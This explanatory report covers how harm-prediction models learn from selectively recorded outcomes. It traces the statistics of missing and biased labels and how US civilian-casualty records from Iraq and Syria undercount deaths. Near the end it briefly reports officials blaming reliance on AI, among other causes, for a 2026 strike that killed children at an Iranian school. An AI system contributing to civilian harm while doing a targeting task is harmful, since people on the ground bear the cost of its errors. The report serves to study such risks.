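# Learning to estimate harm from self-generated and incomplete outcome data

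## What a harm model learns from and how the record can fail

A harm model is a statistical model that predicts how likely an action is to hurt someone, and how badly. A planner gives the model a description of a situation and a proposed action, and the model returns a probability or an expected amount of harm. The planner uses this estimate to decide whether to go ahead, pick a milder option or hold off.

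The model has to learn from the outcomes of past actions. Often the system itself chose those actions, so the data are self-generated and leave out any action it rejected. Often, too, nobody established what an action led to, or someone recorded it incorrectly. Statisticians have long studied incomplete data in missing-data theory, and machine-learning researchers came to a closely related problem through decisions about bail and loans. Both groups want to know when an estimate based on such a record can be trusted, and what an analyst can do when it cannot.

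### Once round the loop

Lending is the simplest case. A bank's model predicts each applicant's chance of default, which is the harm here, and the bank lends to applicants who look safe enough. Months later, it observes which borrowers have repaid, records the results, and fits a new model to the enlarged dataset. The bank then repeats this cycle of predicting, acting, observing, recording and retraining.

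Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) formalize this loop in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In each round, the decision-maker publishes a model and the population responds to it. The decision-maker sees every applicant's features and computes a score, but learns the outcome only for applicants whose score reaches a threshold. The model used to choose borrowers therefore also determines which outcomes are available for retraining. Valdrighi et al. prove that retraining on the accepted cases alone can end arbitrarily far from the right model.

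This situation is called selective labels. A label is the outcome that a model is trained to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court can't find out whether a defendant would fail to return unless the judge releases them.

Medical alerts have the same problem. A model might use a patient's electrocardiogram to warn of acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. But doctors establish the diagnosis only in patients they test, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that testing depends on the patient's characteristics, the clinician's judgment and the available resources. Medical statisticians have called the resulting error "verification bias" since the 1980s. Treatment can also hide outcomes. In neurological prognosis, according to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy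 with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome. For the uncertain cases, the study uses experts' guesses.

An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a test would show which, but a refused loan applicant has no repayment history to find. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for both labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden and labels that exist only if the decision-maker accepts. A harm model usually faces both kinds of missing label, because harm from actions that people took may go unseen and actions that nobody took produce no harm to observe.

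An AI agent's own decisions can determine which outcomes it learns from, with no human involved. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) considers an agent in which a fast component, the gate, scores candidate actions and lets only some of them run. The chance that a candidate appears in the training data is proportional to how often it arises multiplied by the chance that the gate lets it run. If the gate mistakenly gives a good candidate a low score, the candidate may never run, and there will be no outcome to correct the score. A chat assistant whose developers retrain it on user ratings has much the same structure but one more filter, because ratings exist only for replies the assistant gave and only from users who chose to rate them.

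### Whether any military system learns this way

No public evidence has surfaced that any fielded military system retrains a civilian-harm model on the results of its own strikes. The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that merges sensor data and helps officers plan attacks. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, reports that the platform hosts tools, many of them AI-enabled, for tasks that include collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessments. The same software therefore handles both predictions of harm and observations of results. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that after an attack the system can review damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. This is a feedback loop for choosing targets, and it would become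 one for a harm model only if somebody used the civilian toll to correct the next harm estimate.

The training that public sources describe teaches models to recognize objects. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that developers trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate Maven AI capabilities into workflows* (2023), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced image-recognition models for Maven, was training its models on pictures of "destroyed equipment" from Ukraine. The agency also plans to give the models more feedback from analysts, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that people can use the interface to validate the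 labels Maven's software attaches to images. This training and feedback can make a model better at telling a truck from a tank without necessarily making it better at predicting how many people will die.

The official American procedure for estimating civilian harm before a strike relies heavily on reference tables of the distances at which a given weapon endangers structures and people, and of typical population densities for types of building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) acknowledge that the method assumes weapons work as designed and leaves out people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. Joint Staff studies in 2010 and 2018 called for checking the estimates against real-world data, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*. Such checks could correct estimates that are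 too low as well as those that are too high, which also disadvantage the military. Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 Iraq war, complained to Defense Daily that nobody can know whether the models are any good without a comparison after the strike. His team had used historical census figures for Iraq.

In the American case, the retraining step seems to be absent, which is a different problem from retraining badly. This reading is tentative, since most of the public material is American and even there the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains secret. The records of air wars matter here mainly because a learning system would have to learn from them.

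### Notation

Five symbols are enough to describe the loop and its faults.

- x is the situation: everything on file before the action.
- a is the action.
- Y is the true harm the action caused. In the simplest case Y is 1 if it hurt someone and 0 if it did not.
- O is the observation indicator. It equals 1 if someone established and recorded the outcome, and 0 otherwise.
- R is the recorded harm, the value that ends up in the training data.

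If observers always get right what they observe, and the database holds a zero wherever nobody observed anything, then

R = O × Y.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) write their data on medical treatment in this form, using R for the true value, which is Y here. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the same product for decisions such as those made by judges.

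The formula looks harmless, but it contains a trap. R is zero when someone checked and found no harm, and R is also zero when nobody checked. Wei and colleagues keep O in the data as a separate variable, so an analyst can tell the two apart. Many a real database has only one column, and then "no harm found" and "not checked" become the same entry. A model trained on that column estimates

P(R = 1 | x, a) = P(Y = 1 | x, a) × P(O = 1 | x, a, Y = 1),

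which is the true harm rate multiplied by the chance that a harmful outcome gets onto the record. The developers wanted the first factor alone.

### A thousand actions

Suppose a system has carried out 1,000 actions, 500 in the open and 500 against buildings. Harm results from 5% of the actions in the open and 20% of those against buildings. The record includes 80% of the harmful actions in the open, where harm is easy to see, but only 20% of those against buildings, where walls and rubble hide most of the harm. No harmless action is recorded as harmful.

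| | In the open | Against buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 500 | 500 |
| True harm rate | 5% | 20% |
| Harmful actions | 25 | 100 |
| Share of harmful actions detected | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded harms | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded harm rate | 4% | 4% |

Only 40 of the 125 harmful actions are on record, so the overall recorded rate of harm is 4% instead of 12.5%. The shortfall also distorts the comparison between the two settings because it is uneven, with 80 of the 85 missing cases in buildings. The true risk in buildings is four times as high as in the other setting, but harm there is only a quarter as likely to be detected, so the recorded rates are equal. A planner who consults the retrained model therefore has no reason to prefer one setting to the other, and the problem gets worse once the system starts choosing its actions on that basis.

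More data of the same kind will not help determine the true rate of harm. Increasing the number of actions per setting from 500 to 500,000 would reduce the standard error of each recorded rate from about 0.9 percentage points to about 0.03, but the estimate for buildings would still be 4%. That figure is equally consistent with a true rate of 4% and perfect detection, a true rate of 20% with one harm in five detected, or a true rate of 40% with one in ten detected.

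### Biased, missing and strategic

Three different faults can separate R from Y, and they call for different remedies.

A record is missing when nobody established the outcome (O = 0). The remedy is to investigate the outcome, or to reason carefully from cases where the outcome is known.

In a biased record, somebody did establish the outcome but got it wrong in a consistent direction. An assessor who counts casualties from aerial video will tend to miss people under a roof, and watching more videos won't correct this. Shabibi describes a possible example. Near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and American helicopters attacked it. Two farm workers died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right,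 Y is three people, but a database built on the military's first finding has a zero for them.

Filling in missing records with zeros biases the data. A similar problem occurs in medicine, where *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites 2022 research in which unequal testing produced systematically biased training labels.

A report is strategic when the person or system making it has a stake in the consequences and shapes the report accordingly. For example, a unit may report fewer civilian deaths if its commander loses standing over them, while a claimant who expects compensation may report more. Valdrighi and colleagues note that loan applicants may alter their features to win approval without becoming more likely to repay. Correcting for missing reports can increase the incentive to misreport. If an analyst counts every report from a building five times because four in five go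 missing, a false report from that building also counts five times, so anyone who gains from false reports gains more.

### Rubin's classes of missing data

The standard classification for records that are merely missing goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examines when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data incomplete. The classes below use the notation above and assume that x and a are always recorded.

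- Missing completely at random: P(O = 1 | x, a, Y) is the same number for every case.
- Missing at random: P(O = 1 | x, a, Y) may vary with x and a, but given those it does not vary with Y.
- Missing not at random: P(O = 1 | x, a, Y) varies with Y even among cases with the same x and a.

The term "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because such data can be missing very unevenly, as long as the unevenness depends only on recorded information. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, by van Buuren, illustrates the three terms with a bathroom scale. If the battery runs out, readings are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft carpet and someone recorded the type of floor, they are missing at random. If it fails more often under heavy objects, they are missing not at random, because the weight being measured affects whether there is a reading.

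Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random", although Van Buuren credits him with all three categories. They also found that later writers use "missing at random" in two senses. Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. A harm model is retrained on data with a new pattern of gaps each time, so it is safer to require the stricter sense.

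The example of the thousand actions shows how much the estimates depend on the class. Suppose inspectors choose 40% of all actions at random and check them thoroughly. On average, they find 10 harms at 200 sites in the open and 40 at 200 buildings. The rates among checked cases are 5% and 20%, both correct. Even if an analyst enters zeros for the unchecked cases, the rates become 2% and 8%, which are too low but keep the fourfold difference.

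Suppose the inspectors draw 80% of the open sites but only 20% of the buildings, because buildings take longer to inspect. They find 20 harms in the 400 open sites they check and 20 in the 100 buildings, which are the recorded harms in the table. An analyst who has kept O divides by 400 and 100 and recovers the rates of 5% and 20%. Without O, the analyst would divide both counts by 500 and get 4% for each. The data are missing at random, and the whole error comes from treating "not checked" as "no harm found".

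Suppose instead that the inspectors go out only when they hear of a casualty, and that they hear of 80% of those in the open and 20% of those in buildings. The record again contains 20 harms of each kind, but now every checked case is harmful. The rate among checked cases is therefore 100% in both settings, which is useless even if the analyst keeps O. The analyst would also need to know the 80% and 20% figures, which are not in the data.

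Wei and colleagues give examples of data missing not at random. Patients whose symptoms are getting worse are more likely to skip quality-of-life questionnaires. In online advertising, large purchases often begin on a phone and end on a computer, which breaks the link to the advertisement, whereas the absence of a purchase is easy to observe.

Milder bias in choosing what to check is harder to spot than an inspector who only finds harm. Suppose inspectors check 30% of the harmful actions against buildings and 17.5% of the harmless ones, perhaps because grieving neighbours sometimes flag them down. They check 100 buildings and find harm in 30, which implies a true harm rate of about 20%. A random sample of buildings with a true harm rate of 30% would, on average, produce the same record. To tell the two apart, an analyst has to find out who decided which buildings to check and what they already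 knew when they decided.

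## Tracing how harm becomes a record in air wars

An outcome pipeline is the chain of steps between an action and the database entry that a model later treats as the action's result. To map one, an analyst imagines a person harmed by the action and asks, at each step, what could keep that person off the record. The chance that the person goes unrecorded may depend only on recorded facts, such as whether the target was a building, and an analyst can correct for that. It may depend on the harm itself, which makes the data missing not at random. Or it may depend on the estimate that planners made before they acted. This last case is especially troublesome for a system that learns from its own actions, because a low estimate makes people less likely to discover that it was too low.

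Small losses multiply. If harm must pass n steps to reach the record, then

P(O = 1 | x, a, Y = 1) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is the chance that harm which has got this far also gets through the next step. Five steps that each let 80% through leave 33% on the record, so a poor record does not require anybody to have been very careless.

### The evidence from Iraq and Syria

The best material for such a map comes from the US-led air campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of claims that air strikes in Iraq and Syria had harmed civilians between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan, a journalist, obtained the files by suing the Defense Department. The military had judged just over 200 of the claims credible and about 1,100 non-credible. Hathaway, Khan and their assistants looked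 for recurring causes in the credible files and compared those files with public sources, including Airwars' archive. Khan's reporting for the New York Times also covered the sites of 60 incidents judged credible and about three dozen others.

The percentages from this study are not rates for the whole air war. The causes come from incidents that the military had accepted, so they exclude strikes whose harm it did not accept. Hathaway and Khan do not describe the ground sites as a random sample, and reporters made the fullest checks at 35 locations where they could find both the exact point of impact and surviving witnesses. Khan also found missing or incomplete material for 68 incidents in a court index of 130 records.

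A second study approached the system from the inside. Congress ordered it, and the research organization RAND carried it out. McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, interviewed more than 80 officials, planners, operators and aid-group staff, and analysed a random sample drawn from more than 3,000 internal documents. Together the two studies suggest roughly this map:

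| Step | What drops out | What the loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the strike | Nothing yet, but it affects how hard anyone looks later | Length of surveillance, pressure to get approval |
| Strike log | Strikes with missing or wrong coordinates | Clerical error, type of strike |
| Video | People under roofs, rubble and smoke | The setting, and where the victims were |
| Battle damage assessment | Anything other than damage to the target | The earlier estimate |
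| Allegation | Harm that nobody reports | The harm, and who survived to report it |
| Search of the strike logs | Claims that nobody can match to a strike | Quality of the logs, detail in the claim |
| Civilian casualty assessment | Claims without supporting video, people not classed as civilians | Which video exists, and the harm |
| Final count | Victims whom no camera saw | The setting and the harm |

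### The estimate before the strike

The prediction at the start of the chain partly depends on the decision it is meant to inform. In June 2015, the Dutch air force bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in a strike that American planners had prepared. The planners expected no civilian deaths and listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern. They did not know that displaced families were living around the site, and the explosion killed as many as 70 civilians. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that the targeting staff had spent hours reworking the plan to make the damage estimate "executable", and that this was standard practice in the campaign.

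When people adjust an estimate until it passes a threshold, the result partly reflects the threshold. Planners can also choose which period of surveillance to base an estimate on. Before a strike on Mosul's al-Shifa district in February 2017, observers had seen civilians entering the target building, but the casualty estimate that allowed the strike came from a period of surveillance when no civilians appeared. In other Mosul strikes, planners probably relied on brief scans for civilians, although coalition and partner forces had advised residents to shelter at home, where a scan was less likely to detect them.

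Nobody seems to have checked how well the estimates perform overall. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, the strikes predicted to kill two people kill two on average. In 2018, Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, an article co-written by the analyst Larry Lewis, stated that the formal estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". (The article is separate from the Joint Staff's review of the same year, discussed below.) Nothing had changed by about January 2021, when Lewis told Defense Daily that such work had no advocate within the military and no dedicated resources.

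No published calibration has surfaced since then. A revised instruction from the Joint Chiefs has formally required part of the work since 2019: an assessment of collateral damage after a strike. McNerney and colleagues explain that analysts compare this damage with the estimate made beforehand. A pooled study would need these comparisons in one place. The Army was building a data platform for standardized reports of civilian harm but has since stopped paying for the platform, according to the Inspector General of the Department of War (DoW Inspector General, 2026), a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025.

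Calibrating against the existing records could make estimates worse. In the example of the thousand actions, an analyst who compared a correct estimate of 20% for buildings with the recorded 4% would conclude that the method overestimated harm fivefold, and would wrongly lower its estimates. People can make the same mistake informally. The Just Security article warns that if counts after strikes are too low, estimates before strikes will presumably be too low as well. Just Security's *Legal Implications of the Defect in Pentagon’s Civilian Casualty Assessments* points out that the military tries to apply lessons from past strikes to future ones.

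### The strike log and the video

Someone has to record each strike, and McNerney and colleagues found that staff sometimes typed strikes into the log by hand from reports sent by the command responsible. Hathaway and Khan give examples of the resulting errors. For a strike in Mosul in April 2016, the logged position was on the wrong side of the city, more than eight kilometres from the target. For another strike, the file describes a target 11 kilometres north of Raqqa, but the coordinate the military gave Airwars is more than 100 kilometres southeast of the city. One assessment officer wrote that the log "shouldn't be used to identify strikes".

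Some gaps in the records come from typing errors, which probably have little to do with how many people died. Other gaps depend on the type of strike. A planned strike comes with an intelligence file, weapon calculations and a damage estimate, while a strike in defence of troops under fire may have much less documentation. The coalition's casualty team had the most trouble finding video of these defensive strikes. An analyst can allow for this difference if the type of strike is recorded.

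Video misses casualties in a more damaging way. Hathaway and Khan found that footage often lasted only seconds or minutes, too short to show survivors climbing out of a collapsed building or rescuers bringing out the dead. Roofs, market awnings, foliage and smoke also blocked the camera's view. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which assessments from aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them, a detection rate of about 10%. The sample is tiny and includes only cases that somebody thought worth investigating on the ground, but it suggests that the 20% assumed for buildings in the earlier example was fairly generous.

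Sometimes the camera recorded the victim but the analyst misread the footage. In Ramadi in November 2015, observers saw an "unknown heavy object" being dragged into a building that the military then struck. A later review concluded that the object was a small person whose size was consistent with a child's. More footage might not have prevented this mistake.

### Battle damage assessment

Battle damage assessment is the military's process for judging what an attack did to its target. Analysts examine whether the weapon had the intended effect and whether the attack achieved its objective, and they may recommend another strike. Surveillance aircraft record footage for this assessment, and once the analysts consider the mission complete, both move on to the next objective. Hathaway and Khan found that no one was routinely assigned to look for harmed civilians, and that the question often came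 up only after someone alleged a death. They add that this was particularly true when the analysis before the strike had suggested that no civilians were nearby.

At this stage, the earlier prediction starts to affect the data. Suppose planners label 1,000 strikes "no civilians" and another 1,000 "civilians likely", and that 5% of the first group and 20% of the second harm civilians, or 50 and 200 strikes. If analysts check 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, and find all the harm in the strikes they check, they will record about 5 harmful strikes in the first group and 120 in the second. Harm is actually 4 times as common in the second group, but in the record it is 24 times as common. This makes the planners' judgment look far better than it is, and the record omits about 45 of the 50 harmful strikes they had labeled "no civilians".

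The Joint Staff's 2018 review recommended including civilian casualties in battle damage assessments, according to a summary on Just Security, and the 2019 instruction partly adopted this recommendation. Analysts doing the new collateral damage assessment still depend largely on what a camera can capture.

### Allegations and the search for a matching strike

Harm that the damage assessment misses can still enter the record through an allegation. Some allegations come from inside the military, for example when a pilot or an image analyst notices a body. Others come from residents, journalists and monitoring groups such as Airwars, which submitted the claims behind most of the assessments that Hathaway and Khan examined.

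The Joint Staff's 2018 review shows how differently these two channels perform. According to the Department of Defense, the review covered casualties from American air and artillery strikes in the Middle East and Africa commands from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues report two of its figures. External sources reported 58% of the civilian casualties that the military identified in those years, while military sources helped to identify 168 of 191 credible incidents in the campaign against ISIS. Both figures can be true because the military was good at noticing harm in small incidents in the open or in vehicles, but bad at noticing harm from strikes on buildings, which tend to kill many more people.

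If both figures described the same set of incidents, those known only from outside sources would have involved about ten times as many casualties, on average, as the others. The military's own sources would then have caught 88% of the incidents but 42% of the casualties. Both percentages would be too high, because they leave out any harm that neither the military nor outside sources reported.

Whether anyone reports a death can depend on who the victim's relatives happen to be. An American strike on two homes in Mosul in September 2015 killed four members of one extended family. An equipment error had left no video. The military opened a review partly because a relative by marriage, a Yale professor, had written about the deaths in the New York Times, a connection most families in Mosul lacked.

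An assessor who receives a claim first looks for a strike that matches it. More than half of the claims the military judged non-credible failed at this step because assessors found no recorded strike in the area, and about a quarter failed because they lacked details such as a specific location. Most of the errors caused by the faulty logs therefore occurred at the matching step. In one case, reporters gave the military the exact position of a Mosul house where three civilians had died in January 2017. The military rejected the claim in 2020 because it said the coalition had not acted in the area, although its own experts had earlier identified a probable strike about 30 metres away.

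Assessors' unfamiliarity with local customs also kept harm off the record. When social media posts described a strike on a funeral in Mosul, the assessing officer searched for strikes on the nearest cemetery and found none, although the video posted with the claim showed the entrance to a house and Muslims rarely hold funerals at cemeteries. Assessors closed some other claims because there had been too many strikes in the district to review them all, so heavy bombing could itself prevent harm from being recorded.

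### "Credible" or "non-credible"

A claim that passes the search goes to a civilian casualty assessment. A team gathers the strike records, chat logs and any video. The unit that carried out the strike usually helps, and in many incidents it did the investigating itself. The claim is "credible" if the reviewers judge it more likely than not that the strike injured or killed a civilian. A commander may then order a fuller investigation into the causes, which happened in just under 12% of the credible cases Hathaway and Khan studied.

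The reviewers relied almost entirely on video. In all the files, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which American officials visited the site and one more in which they interviewed survivors or eyewitnesses. Missing footage tended to count against the claim. A reviewer checking a report that strikes had killed 12 civilians in al-Bab, Syria, in February 2017 found three strikes in the area but no footage or chat logs, and recommended closing the case. Another officer was about to reject a claim from Mosul when the unit, after several requests, produced a video of the blast hitting civilians. The officer wrote that the evidence would have been insufficient without it.

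Published summaries concealed the difference between a negative finding and a failure to look. The press release about the Mosul funeral attributed the decision to a review of "available information and strike video", but the assessment included no video. Anyone building a training set from such releases would code the case as O = 1 and Y = 0, when the correct entry is O = 0.

Assessors can also leave a person out of the record of civilian harm by not classifying them as a civilian. Central Command concluded that a 2019 strike near Baghuz, Syria, had killed 16 fighters and four civilians. It did not classify another 60 of the dead as civilians, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms, the New York Times reported. A model trained on records of civilian deaths will reflect whatever rule the assessors used in such cases.

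### What reporters found on the ground

The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) compared the official files with the newspaper's own visits to casualty sites. Officials admitted that the military had not analysed the assessments in aggregate itself. Hathaway and Khan repeat the main comparisons:

| | Military's records | Sites that reporters visited |
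|---|---|---|
| Incidents involving mistaken identity of the target | 4% | 17% |
| Incidents in which the military failed to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% |
| Incidents that killed or injured children | 27% | 62% |
| Share of casualties from strikes that set off secondary explosions | nearly a third | half |

The two columns describe different sets of incidents, so 27 divided by 62 is not an estimate of how often the military notices a child. If reporters were more likely to visit large strikes on homes, they would have found more children among the victims even if the official files were perfect.

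The comparison of totals is stronger evidence because it covers incidents the military had accepted. Reporters verified nearly twice as many casualties as the military acknowledged, although they left out the wives and children of ISIS fighters, whose details were hard to confirm. For a strike in Mosul in March 2016, the military accepted that ten children had died, while reporters found that 21 members of civilian families had been killed. After a strike on a motorcycle that June, the military counted two injured civilians, both visible in the footage. Reporters found five dead and four injured, most of whom had been out of the camera's view. Doubling the official total would still not give the true toll, because the comparison doesn't show how many casualties to add for the claims the military rejected.

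The record also distorts the mix of causes. More than half of the credible cases involved someone who moved into the camera's view after the weapon was released, but these cases accounted for only 10% of acknowledged casualties. This kind of harm is the easiest to see on video. A model trained on the credible incidents, each with equal weight, would learn that civilians are harmed mainly when they move into view after a weapon is released.

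Human readers may have drawn similar lessons. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, the 2018 review concluded that the process for identifying targets had sufficient guidance and did not add to the risk for civilians. Two members of the study group noted that misidentification was nonetheless a main cause of casualties, citing a Joint Staff report on earlier operations. An assessor working from the original intelligence will struggle to recognize misidentification, so its 4% share in the files may understate the problem and make the review's conclusion look safer than it is.

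### One building in Mosul

The deadliest incident the military has admitted in its campaign in Iraq shows how the steps fit together. On March 17, 2017, two ISIS snipers in a building in the al-Jadidah district of west Mosul were firing at Iraqi troops within 65 metres. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Planners believed civilians were unlikely to be inside, though the documents Defense Daily reviewed conflict on this point. Because the situation was urgent, the planners made no new damage estimate just before the strike.

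An American aircraft dropped one guided bomb, which killed the snipers, so the strike succeeded by the usual standard of battle damage assessment. The bomb also set off explosives in the building, which collapsed on the people sheltering on the lower floors. At least 101 civilians died there and four more died in a neighbouring building.

Reports from outside surprised the military. Airwars alleged casualties near a hospital in the same district on the same day, but assessors did not take the allegation further because, they said, they could not narrow down the possible strikes without the exact time. But in this instance the military also ordered a full investigation, and its officers inspected the site, the only such visit in the files that Hathaway and Khan studied. McNerney and colleagues describe the work that followed an unnamed coalition strike in Iraq, where ten people had to reconstruct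 three days of strikes from several incompatible systems before they could tell whether a coalition bomb had hit the building.

The investigation recorded 105 deaths. The New York Times gives the military's count for the whole campaign in Iraq and Syria as 1,417 civilians killed, so a single site visit accounts for about 7% of the official toll. If nobody had visited the site, the file might well have contained a prediction of few or no civilians and a recorded outcome of zero, and a calibration study would have counted the prediction as a success.

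The visit established the number of victims more firmly than the cause. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, wrote that the commander who approved the strike would not have done so if he had known how many civilians were inside. According to the official report, ISIS had planted the explosives and deliberately drawn fire onto the building. Hathaway and Khan object that the military was turning its own ignorance into an accusation. The dispute matters for a harm model because a developer who codes the case as enemy deception may set it aside as an outlier, while one who codes it as undetected civilians would raise the estimated risk for every building that nobody has watched.

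### The evidence standard and its critics

The military has reasons for how it weighs claims. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) argues that information in war is often missing or incomplete, and that "more likely than not" reflects a command's best understanding at the time. It says that reports from aid groups and the media can be valuable but may be incomplete or wrong on their own, and that the department has planning data and intelligence that outsiders lack. Assessors must also watch for disinformation. The coalition had few ground troops in Iraq and Syria who could have protected investigators visiting the sites.

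The written standard is not especially strict. A claim passes if there is some reason to believe that a strike harmed civilians and no stronger reason to believe that it did not. McNerney and colleagues objected that assessors often rejected claims when a strike had hit a building and the military's own images showed no casualties, which in effect required proof from military sources. In March 2017, American forces struck a school near Raqqa that they believed ISIS fighters were using. The military rejected the first reports of civilian deaths because its images did not confirm them. It reversed the decision after Human Rights Watch supplied interviews with local people, including relatives of the victims.

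Bayes' rule shows how much weight a clear video deserves. Suppose that an allegation, taken alone, makes it 60% likely that a strike harmed civilians, and that a harmless strike never appears harmful on video. Suppose also that video misses 20% of harmful strikes in the open and 90% of those on buildings, the second figure being close to the Afghan result. After a clear video, the probability of harm is

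- in the open: (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 23%
- in a building: (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4) = 57%

The same footage should lead an assessor to reject the claim about the open site but barely affect the claim about the building, which remains more likely than not. If there is no video and its absence is unrelated to the harm, the probability stays at 60%. On these numbers, an assessor who rejects both building claims breaks the military's own rule.

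Even a perfectly applied threshold produces poor training labels. If 100 claims each have a 40% chance of being true, the assessors should reject every one, and the database will show no harm even though about 40 of the strikes probably caused some. An official deciding whether to acknowledge a death may need a yes-or-no verdict, but someone training a model would do better to keep the probability. McNerney and colleagues recommend that the military use a range of casualty estimates.

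### Since February 2025

For a few years the military worked to fix many of these faults. A 2022 action plan on civilian harm set out 133 actions, and a department-wide instruction in December 2023 established standard procedures. Under that instruction, assessors must not have been directly involved in the incident and must search a suitably wide area and period for matching strikes. They should also ask the source of a claim for missing details where practicable. The Inspector General found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives.

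That month, senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires, and the Army also proposed scrapping the plan and the instruction. The Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the system had already stopped working. The plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024, the center had lost leaders and many staff, and an official at one combatant command said the command had shed most of its civilian-harm personnel and functions by March 2025. The data platform, due in October 2025, never arrived. The Joint Staff disputed parts of this account and said the department's components were still meeting their legal duties.

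The Department of War concluded that three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Because the areas were contested, the units involved used intelligence, imagery and public reports instead of visiting the sites or interviewing witnesses. The military can therefore acknowledge a large number of casualties without visiting the sites. Fifteen other reported incidents in Yemen were still under assessment in February 2026, and the published total does not count any casualties from them.

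The annual report covers only 2025, so it omits the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. A strike early in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials quoted in press accounts, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. Until it does, a dataset built from official assessments should record the harm at Minab as missing rather than zero.

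## Checking whether the system's own choices hide its errors

When a system retrains on its own results, errors in the record also affect which actions planners choose next. In the example of the thousand actions, 5% of the actions in the open and 20% of those against buildings caused harm, but the recorded rate was 4% for both. Suppose developers retrain the model on that record. It then predicts 4% for both, so planners have no reason to avoid buildings, and 800 of the next thousand actions are against buildings.

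| | First thousand | Second thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the open | 500 | 200 |
| Actions against buildings | 500 | 800 |
| Harmful actions | 125 | 170 |
| Recorded harms | 40 | 40 |
| Share of harmful actions on record | 32% | 24% |

True harm rises by 36%, but recorded harm stays the same because the recorded rate is 4% in both settings. Any mix of a thousand actions produces about 40 recorded harms, even if all of them are building cases, 200 of which would hurt someone. A reviewer who compares the forecast with the record finds 40 harms predicted and 40 recorded. The extra building cases also shrink the standard error of the 4% estimate from about 0.9 to 0.7 percentage points, which makes the model look more trustworthy even though it is causing more harm.

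### When the estimate is too high

An overestimate of an action's harm can last even if outcomes are recorded perfectly, because the system stops taking the action and gets no new outcomes to correct the estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. People and organizations that repeat what worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

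A few bad results can make a system abandon an action that is safer than it appears. Suppose a system tries each new kind of action four times and drops any kind that causes harm in more than 10% of trials. An action with a true harm rate of 5% has a 19% chance of causing harm at least once in four trials. If it does, the system estimates its harm rate at 25% or more and never tries it again.

Valdrighi and colleagues use an extreme case of this kind, in which every applicant would repay, in their proof about retraining on accepted loan applicants. The model has one adjustable number, and whenever it is above zero the bank rejects 90% of applicants. Retraining on the other 10%, who all repay, raises the number to the top of its allowed range. If that range is wide, the model ends up wrongly predicting almost certain default for the rejected 90%.

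*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that taking an action less often is enough to cause the bias, even if the system never gives the action up completely. The paper's examples use payoffs, so the signs reverse for harm. Suppose a learner measures the harm from an action twice, then takes one more measurement if the average was above the true value and ten more if it was below. A first average that is one unit too high ends up, on average, two-thirds of a unit too high, while one that is one unit too low ends up only a sixth of a unit too low, because ten new measurements dilute the error more than one does. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the final estimate is too high by 0.14 standard deviations on average, even though the learner simply averages its measurements.

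Denrell proves that this happens with any distribution, provided higher measured harm always leads to fewer further trials. Bayesian learners, who account for the size of their samples, are unbiased on average, but with normal distributions most of them still overestimate the harm.

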